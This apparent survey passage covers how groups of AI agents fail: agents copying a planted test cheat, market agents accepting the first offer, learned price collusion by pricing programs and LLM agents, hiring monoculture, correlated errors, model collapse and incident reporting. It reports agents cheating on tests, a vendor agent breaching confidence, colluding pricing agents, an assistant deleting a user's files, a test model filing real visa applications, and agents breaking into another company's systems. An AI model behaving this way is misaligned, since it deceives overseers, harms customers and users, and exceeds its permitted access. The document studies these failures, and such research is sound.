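Every task in the 17 experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Of the 20,111 agents, 16,129 were GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiments are strong evidence that an example can cause other agents to cheat, but they do not show how often a first cheat appears in real projects or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread the same way.

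### A market where the first offer wins

Agents may also do business with unfamiliar agents. To study this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). In one version, 100 agents order food for customers from 300 agents that represent Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searches for restaurants, asks about dishes and amenities, receives offers and pays for one.

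The customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but the value counts only if the restaurant meets every requirement. Suppose a meal with parking is worth $40 to a customer and the agent pays $18. The customer gains $22 if the restaurant has parking and loses the $18 if it doesn't.

The agents' instructions were to meet all the requirements at the lowest price, but they tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from lowering its prices.

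When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable restaurants, some of which replied first. This fits the agents' preference for early offers, but the researchers did not test the explanation separately. When the search returned only the three best matches, the total gain was close to the maximum with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

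All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Unlike real customers, the simulated ones never returned to the same restaurant or learned from a bad meal. A market operator might avoid the race for speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and delivering them together, but the experiments did not test this.

### How organisations use agents now

None of the runs described so far involved a company's customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also reports what people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups said they were using in mid-2026. Systems in which agents coordinate by design were rare. In some customer service systems, one agent passes each query to a specialist agent, but it usually passes on the whole conversation and only one agent is active at a time. This makes the kind of misunderstanding that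 stopped the phone agent unlikely.

Programming is the main exception, because some coding products divide a task among several agents working in parallel. Agents belonging to different employees can also affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code, even if nobody meant to connect them. Vaid's experiments come closest to this practice because their agents read one another's code. The Salesforce scenarios and the Microsoft market mostly represent arrangements companies are still preparing for.

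### Testing the group

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The experiments support this. A tester who gave GPT-5.6 Luna a programming problem on its own would usually have seen it follow the rule. The better shopping models, if given a list of identical restaurants, would have shown almost no preference for the first one. Their strong preference for the first restaurant to reply appeared only when offers arrived one after another.

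A test of the whole group should therefore reproduce the conditions in which its members influence one another. If agents will have private files, the test should give each of them different files without telling them who has what. If they will read a shared record, the record should contain other agents' work, including some bad work that the system has accepted. The test group should be as large as the one planned for use, since lead agents in larger groups more often finished before all the others had replied.

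A tester can measure how far an error spreads by putting one wrong figure into one agent's files and counting how many of the other agents repeat it, notice it or correct it. Running the same task without the error gives a comparison, and replacing one agent at a time helps to show where the weakness is. These tests take many more runs than testing each agent once. Even a system of four agents, with three candidate models for each, has 81 possible combinations.

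Groups of agents are also harder to score. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tests for such groups, reports that failed runs often finish without an error message. Several AI judges given the same final answer, along with the correct one, sometimes disagreed about what had gone wrong. Where possible, testers should compare an agent's statements with the record of what it did, as the Salesforce researchers did, instead of relying on another model's judgment. They should also score each agent separately on how well it served its principal, because a single score for the deal would have hidden the vendor's breach of confidence.

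Reid and colleagues also recommend introducing a group of agents to real work in stages and studying data from its use along the way. Someone also has to be able to act on the findings. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends checks wherever one component passes work to another, with the results sent to a person who has the authority to respond.

Testers should also try giving the whole job to one agent. Cemri and colleagues point out that teams of agents often do little better than single agents on common benchmarks. When the results are about equal, the single agent is the better choice because it can't lose information in handoffs or copy other agents.

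## What goes wrong when separate AI systems share a market, a road or a source?

AI systems can fail together even if they never exchange messages. They may react to one another, as when two programs each set their price based on the other's, or make the same mistakes because they use the same model or learned from similar data. The most dramatic cases, a book priced at $23 million and the Flash Crash of 2010, involved programs that followed fixed rules, not machine learning. Programs that learn can keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Simulations show this clearly, but the best evidence from a real market is one study of German petrol stations.

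### A book for $23 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54. The two new copies started at $1,730,045.91, according to the part of Eisen's account reprinted in *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*.

The two sellers set their prices automatically. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) explains that a seller called profnath charged 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook, which made its copy slightly cheaper. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price. That markup would make sense if bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order.

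When both programs had updated once, the price had changed by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round therefore added about 27% to the price. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. When profnath's copy cost $1.73 million, bordeebook's cost about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds took bordeebook's price to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Profnath then noticed and intervened.

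Each program simply multiplied the other seller's price by a fixed number, without learning anything. Each rule works well against an ordinary competitor. If a rival holds its price at $40, profnath's rule gives $39.93 and bordeebook's gives $50.82, and both stay there. When the two rules respond to each other, prices keep rising only if the product of their multipliers is above 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the loop.

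Such rules were common. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a report that sellers could use software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. The book's price was absurd enough to be harmless and to make the book famous, but few people would have noticed if the pricing loop had stopped at $60.

### Cars honking at one another

Copies of a single system can trigger each other in a similar way. In summer 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis waited between rides in a rented car park in San Francisco. As a safety feature, they honked when another vehicle reversed towards them. This led to chain reactions of honking that kept the neighbours awake, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*.

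The cars use machine learning to recognise what is around them, but the horn feature amounted to a simple rule. The rule makes sense on a street, where the horn can alert a driver who is reversing without having looked behind, but in the car park the reversing vehicles were other Waymo cars. A test with one Waymo car and one human driver would have shown the feature working as intended.

Although Waymo controlled every car involved, the honking that began on 28 July continued after at least two software updates, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

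### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, which was then its largest fall within a day. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published their explanation that September.

Markets were already nervous about the European economy, and buyers were becoming scarce. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) recounts that an investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The value of these contracts, called E-minis, follows an index of large US companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

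Trading volume was a poor proxy that day for how much the market could absorb, because fast automated traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Every resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

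The fall spread through arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. Traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, so share prices fell too. Many other firms then withdrew, which left hardly any buyers, and some shares traded at absurd prices, in some cases one cent. The futures market began to recover after its exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

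The selling program followed a fixed rule, and the regulators' explanation does not depend on machine learning. How much the program contributed to the crash is still disputed. Waddell & Reed, the firm widely reported to be the seller, said that it was one of possibly 250 firms trading the contracts that day and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with a plan to cancel them, so as to mislead other traders. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016.

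Sarao's guilty plea does not establish how much of the crash he caused. He had used the same method on many other days without a crash. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", which still seems right. A large sale, a misleading measure of demand and a shortage of buyers were much more dangerous together than separately.

### Learning not to compete

Competition law typically targets agreements between companies to keep prices high. Companies can also collude tacitly, without communicating, when each keeps its price high because it expects that a price cut would start a price war.

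In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that programs can learn to collude on prices by trial and error. They simulated a market in which two companies each used a program to set prices through Q-learning, a simple form of machine learning. The programs knew nothing about the market at the start and could not communicate with each other.

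Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both companies' prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so it kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. An estimate represents the total profit to expect from charging that price, including profit in later periods. After each period, the program updated the one estimate it had just tested:

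new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α determines how fast the program learns, and a profit one period later is worth δ = 0.95 times the same profit now. The program chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price it estimated to be best.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

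The profit measure is 0 if the companies compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both would. The programs reached about 0.85 in the main experiment, which had two companies. The figure was 0.64 with three companies and 0.56 with four.

High profits alone would not prove collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to discover that a price cut pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In this market, production costs 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A typical sequence goes like this:

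1. Both programs charge 1.78.
2. The researchers make the first program charge less for one period, and it wins customers.
3. In the next period the second program cuts its price by about 13%, to around 1.54. The first program, free to choose again, also charges a low price.
4. Both then raise their prices step by step, and in most cases the price war is over after five to seven periods.

In more than 95% of cases, a program that cut its price lost more profit during the price war than it gained from the cut. Cutting the price typically left a program 3% to 4% worse off. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could respond to a cut, prices fell close to the competitive level. This is strong evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

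Pricing programs can also arrive at high prices without punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites an argument by Abada and Lambin (2023) that seemingly collusive prices come from programs exploring too little. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) describes simulations in which programs too simple to learn punishment still arrived at high prices through statistical errors. Customers pay too much in either case, but the cause matters to a regulator. Better exploration might correct an error, but it would not remove a punishment that works.

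### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how it affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing patterns that suggested it. A station might also adopt the software because its local market is changing, and those changes could themselves affect margins. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

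The 2020 working paper from this research estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. This pattern fits programs that respond to each other, since a lone adopter should also have benefited if the software had helped only by predicting demand better.

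Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that the rise took a couple of years, which suggests gradual learning. But the researchers who studied the stations inferred from prices whether a station used software. They could not look inside the programs, so the study does not establish whether the programs punished price cuts, or even whether they learned.

### Is the learning too slow?

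Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical set-up. If prices change every hour, that is 97 years. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that the losses from so much experimenting would bankrupt a real company or get its managers fired. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that companies use Q-learning to set prices. It also cites a study in which collusion broke down when researchers moved programs to a different market from the one they were trained in.

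Frick tested whether a more modern method learns faster. A Q-learning program that tries a price of 1.70 learns nothing about 1.71, because it treats every price as a separate option. Frick's programs used neural networks that estimate profit as a smooth function of price, so each result also updates the estimates for nearby prices. These programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

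This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Fifty thousand hours is still almost six years, and demand, costs and the number of competitors stayed fixed throughout, which is rare in real markets over that long a period.

Language models avoid the problem because they have already learned a great deal about business before they set their first price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into almost the same simulated market for 300 periods, which would take less than two weeks if prices changed hourly. In each period, an agent saw up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not communicate with each other.

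They still settled on prices above the competitive level. How far above depended on innocuous-looking wording in their instructions. A version that repeated that profit was the goal led to profits close to a monopoly's. When the instructions instead added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, prices were lower, at about 1.69 on average, but still well above the competitive 1.47.

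To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with one sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agents' prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. Concern about price wars is therefore part of the cause, but the effect was small, and the researchers had also erased the agents' other notes.

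They repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Its average price was 1.79, and its profit gain by Calvano and colleagues' measure was about 0.43. That was roughly half what the Q-learning programs achieved, but GPT-5.2 needed no training in that market.

### Sellers that differ

Most of these studies give every seller the same program with the same settings, which *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) calls "highly unrealistic". In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They told patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

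| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion is weaker when sellers have different aims or different information. An agent without access to its competitor's past prices can't reliably tell when to punish a price cut, which supports efforts by competition authorities to stop rivals from sharing price data. But pairing models of different sizes barely weakened collusion, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Two shops using different models may therefore compete no harder than two using the same one.

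With five sellers, collusion practically disappeared during the experiment, so the risk is greatest in markets with few sellers. Keppo and colleagues also note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for researchers to study the effects in real markets. The experiments are a good reason to monitor prices, but they do not show how much customers are overpaying.

### Ten rejections from one model

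Systems can also fail together without reacting to each other. If many employers use the same model to screen candidates, an applicant it underrates has little chance with any of them.

Suppose every employer interviews the top 25% of its applicants. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen applicant gets no interview.

| Applications sent | Employers judge independently | All employers use one model |
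|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 24% | 75% |
| 10 | 6% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 75% |

The figures for independent employers are 0.75 raised to the power of the number of applications. If all ten employers use the same model for similar jobs, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all. The employers offer as many interviews in total as they would if they chose independently, but all the interviews go to the same quarter of the applicants.

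Employers can lose too if they all adopt the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers as a group can then make worse choices, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces and nothing unusual happens. When recruiters judge separately, one may recognise a good applicant whom another has missed, and a shared model removes that second opinion.

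Buying from different suppliers is only a partial remedy. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that systems trained on the same data reliably tend to fail the same people, even if the models are separate. Results were mixed for systems adapted from one large general model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market with real résumés, real job descriptions and 20 language models. When each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the models' judgements had been independent, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so errors don't explain the whole gap.

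*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared model raises the risk of shutting people out altogether, partly because a person can take only one job. If the same few applicants receive all the offers, they will decline most of them, and employers will move down their lists. Kim, Garg and colleagues ran a second simulation, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, that allowed for this. When all employers used one model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the top candidates could choose among many offers. But employers were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had judged best.

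The shared model also made it less useful to apply for many jobs. With independent employers, someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one. With one model, they were only about twice as likely. A shared model need not leave more people out of work, but if it is still in use at the next job search, it will probably exclude many of the same people.

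### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues also measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a test with four options per question, models picking among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs from a set of 71 models agreed 60% of the time. On a second test, mostly with ten options, pairs from a set of 349 models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

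Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Shared training data may be one reason. Another is that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two good students who have never met may fall for the same trick question, so agreement above chance does not prove that models have a common source.

Shared errors, whatever their cause, limit the popular safeguard of asking several models and taking the majority answer. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions with the same answer, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

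*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. If both models would give the same false answer, the grader marks it as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

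### Models trained on model output

Developers collect training data from the web, where AI-written text is spreading, and some also generate training text on purpose. Models can therefore affect later models, including other companies', through a slow feedback loop. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme version, in which each model in a series was trained on the output of the one before. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) explains that such models progressively lose information about the real data, a deterioration called model collapse.

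When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things are the easiest to lose. Suppose 1% of the recipes in a collection use saffron. A model learns this correctly and writes 100 recipes, from which the next model learns. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains saffron, and if so, no later model in the series will include it in recipes. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof for a simple statistical model in which each bell curve is fitted to samples from the previous one. The curves become narrower until every sample is practically the same.

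In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that each model's output replaces the old data. When they kept the original human data and added each model's output to it, collapse no longer occurred.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model has to learn only the average height in a town, from 1,000 real measurements. It then generates 1,000 artificial heights around its estimate for the next model, and so on. Set the expected squared error of the first estimate at 1. If each batch replaces the one before, every new batch adds another random error of the same size. If the batches accumulate, the second is half of the data, the third is a third, and the nth is 1/n. Each shifts the average by only that fraction of its own error, so the total squared error is

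1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65.

| Models in the series | Error if each batch replaces the last | Error if batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Keeping the real data stops the error from growing without limit, but the error is still larger than the 1 that the real measurements give alone. Larger models can show the same disadvantage. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which models trained on accumulated data did worse than a model trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports stronger objections, including an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since researchers use "model collapse" for both endless deterioration and a lasting loss of quality.

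Fresh human data protects against model collapse better than old data alone. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations if each round of training includes too little fresh human data. Training successive models on no human data is a worst case, because existing human writing doesn't vanish when models add to it. But developers can't easily measure how much of the newer text is human, since much AI writing looks human too. Keeping old data also doesn't remove new falsehoods. Once a journal has printed an invented reference, the next model may learn it along with the real ones.

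## How are failures found after release, and what do the counts show?

A failure becomes known only if somebody can notice it and has a reason to report it. Public records therefore contain many visible failures, such as fake citations and stalled driverless taxis, but few biased rankings or failures that arise between companies. The two main incident databases are good guides to what can go wrong, but their totals don't show whether AI is becoming safer, because they also depend on how much people use AI and on what journalists and editors look for. Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps, but the American ones mostly concern catastrophes.

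### Who notices

Users notice failures that interrupt them. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor, during a routine edit, though the files were later recoverable. Other failures are harder to notice. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system sees no error, and neither does a reader who believes a false answer.

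Opponents in court benefit from finding errors, so they catch some that users miss. *Judicial integrity*, the AI Incident Database's page on incidents affecting the courts, includes a lawsuit in which Walmart's lawyers spotted that the other side had cited invented cases. It also includes the case of a Tennessee woman who spent nearly six months in jail after police in North Dakota reportedly relied on a mistaken facial recognition match. Her lawyers reportedly produced records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the alleged fraud. Harms rarely reach court when they are too small to justify a lawyer's fee, or when the people harmed never learn that software was involved.

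Journalists favour events that are striking and easy to explain, so a slow drift in a hospital's risk scores is unlikely to make the news. Outside researchers can detect such patterns, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the software that used cost as a measure of illness. But they need data that companies rarely share, and the product may have changed by the time they publish.

Companies are best placed to find failures because they hold the logs. Waymo found its school bus fault by investigating a rise in one statistic. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but, when that form failed to load, found the real one online and submitted it there.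 The department processed none of the applications, and might have assumed a careless person had filed them.

Company monitoring misses whatever the company doesn't think to measure, and the company may keep what it does find private. Companies now decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had entered. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, but it did not bring the break-ins to public attention.

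### An archive of press reports

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to give AI a shared record of accidents like aviation's. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A report is a source, usually a news article, and one incident may have several reports. People submit reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or one already in the database.

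The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires editors to check that there was a specific event with harm or near harm, and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and records who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. Editors do not investigate whether the source is right, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

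Near harm has a narrower meaning in this guide than the database's one-line definition suggests, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. An incident counts if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. It would also count if a driverless car missed a pedestrian because she jumped back, but normally not if the car braked just in time.

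The number of new entries has been rising:

| Period | New entries |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

These figures come from the entry numbers in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) and in the roundups of February 2026 and August 2026. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database have since passed 1,780. Part of the jump in the last period came from one editor, Atherton, who worked backwards through the local press in Kosovo while looking at fake videos around an election there. About 15 of the 148 new entries concern that country. Other new entries describe events from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

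Entries also vary greatly in how much they cover. One can cover a single fake video of a politician, while another covers all the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California that spring.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of the database's incidents as intentionally caused, so many entries are not accidental failures. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and only five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. The second number is poor evidence that such harms are rare, because people may never learn that a hiring program marked them down, whereas those who lose money to a cloned voice eventually find out.

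### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD's monitor is much larger because language models do the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the day's events involve AI.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
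3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label decides how the monitor lists the event.
4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three articles, and checks whether the event resembles an existing entry.

The OECD does not verify the articles. Machine-written labels can also be wrong. For example, the entry on the PocketOS deletion lists "real estate" among the affected industries, although the company's customers rent out cars. The monitor collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A lawsuit that stays in the news for months could therefore count several times.

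The scope is very wide because it includes hazards, which need only be a plausible source of future harm. Entries from November 2026 include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data centre parts. Neither describes an AI system going wrong, and the AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject both because no specific harmful event occurred.

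The OECD's total of incidents and hazards was about 18,935 when the newest entries were from 10 November 2026. The total can also fall. It was about 17,629 with entries up to 14 September and about 17,048 with entries up to 16 September, possibly because the OECD is relabelling old entries by its current method. A drop of nearly 600 in two days cannot reflect real events, so small changes in the total mean little.

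The OECD also notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Total AI news is the wrong denominator for judging safety, because the share would fall if newspapers printed twice as many articles about AI companies' stock prices, even if no system had improved.

### Twice the incidents at half the rate

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things: how often people use AI, how often a use leads to an incident, and what share of incidents somebody records. Suppose that people use a certain kind of assistant 10 million times in one year, with 20 incidents per million uses, and that half of the incidents reach a database. The database gains 100 entries. The next year it gains 200. All four of these explanations fit:

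| What changed | Uses | Incidents per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use quadrupled and the assistant became safer | 40 million | 10 | 50% | 200 |
| Use doubled | 20 million | 20 | 50% | 200 |
| The assistant became more dangerous | 10 million | 40 | 50% | 200 |
| Reporting improved | 10 million | 20 | 100% | 200 |

In the first row, the count doubles while the rate per use halves. Each use is safer, although the total harm is greater.

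The real figures allow the same range of explanations. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%, according to the security consultancy RockCyber. If use grew by more than that in 2025 and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per use fell. Nobody publishes a count of uses that matches the database's scope, so this rate can't be calculated. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating the counts as safety rates.

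A count of failures is more informative when divided by the amount of use, as in aviation. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The number of deaths alone would understate the improvement, because people now fly much more.

Driverless cars come closest to this among AI systems. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and anyone who knows the miles driven can turn those reports into a crash rate. The figures in Waymo's analysis work out to about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo also accounts for at least six of the 18 entries on physical systems in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, but those entries alone don't show that its cars injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do.

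Chatbots and agents have no unit of use as natural as the mile is for cars. A company could count answers, conversations or users, but an agent that works through 100 steps has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that names a capital city. Reviewers can get around incomplete reporting by checking a random sample of conversations. If they read 1,000 and find a harmful false statement in 12, the estimated rate is 1.2%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. This works only for fairly common failures, because the sample will almost certainly not include a disaster that happens once in a million conversations.

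### What companies must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on reporting, summarised here with their main triggers.

| Law | Who must report | Main triggers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days |
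| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents of the same kinds | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights | 72 hours |

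The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has the widest reach, because "high-risk" includes software for hiring, credit and education. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the reporting deadline depends on the type and severity of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns as the first aim of reporting.

That system will start late. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of Chapter III, which defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in a later chapter, so its start date is less clear, but it can hardly do much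 before the definition it relies on takes effect.

The delay did not cover the reporting duty on the largest general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives New York's threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. California's threshold is nearly the same. New York also exempts companies' reports from its public records law, which may make companies more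 candid but prevents their competitors and customers from learning from the reports.

For the four kinds of failure, the practical coverage looks like this:

| Failure | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Only if a high-risk system causes serious harm | Only if serious harm follows | Almost never |
| Biased recommendations | Yes, if they breach fundamental rights law | Possibly, for the same reason | No |
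| Brittle automation | Yes, if the harm is serious | Rarely | Almost never |
| Interacting systems | Yes in principle, but hard to recognise | Yes in principle, but hard to recognise | Only after a catastrophe, or loss of control that injures someone |

Probably none of the four duties would cover an invented court citation or most Waymo failures. US regulators receive reports of Waymo failures under vehicle safety law instead. Article 73 is the only one of the four likely to produce many reports of biased hiring software, and only if the provider discovers the bias.

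The state laws can also miss serious events involving the most advanced models. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the EU rules covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

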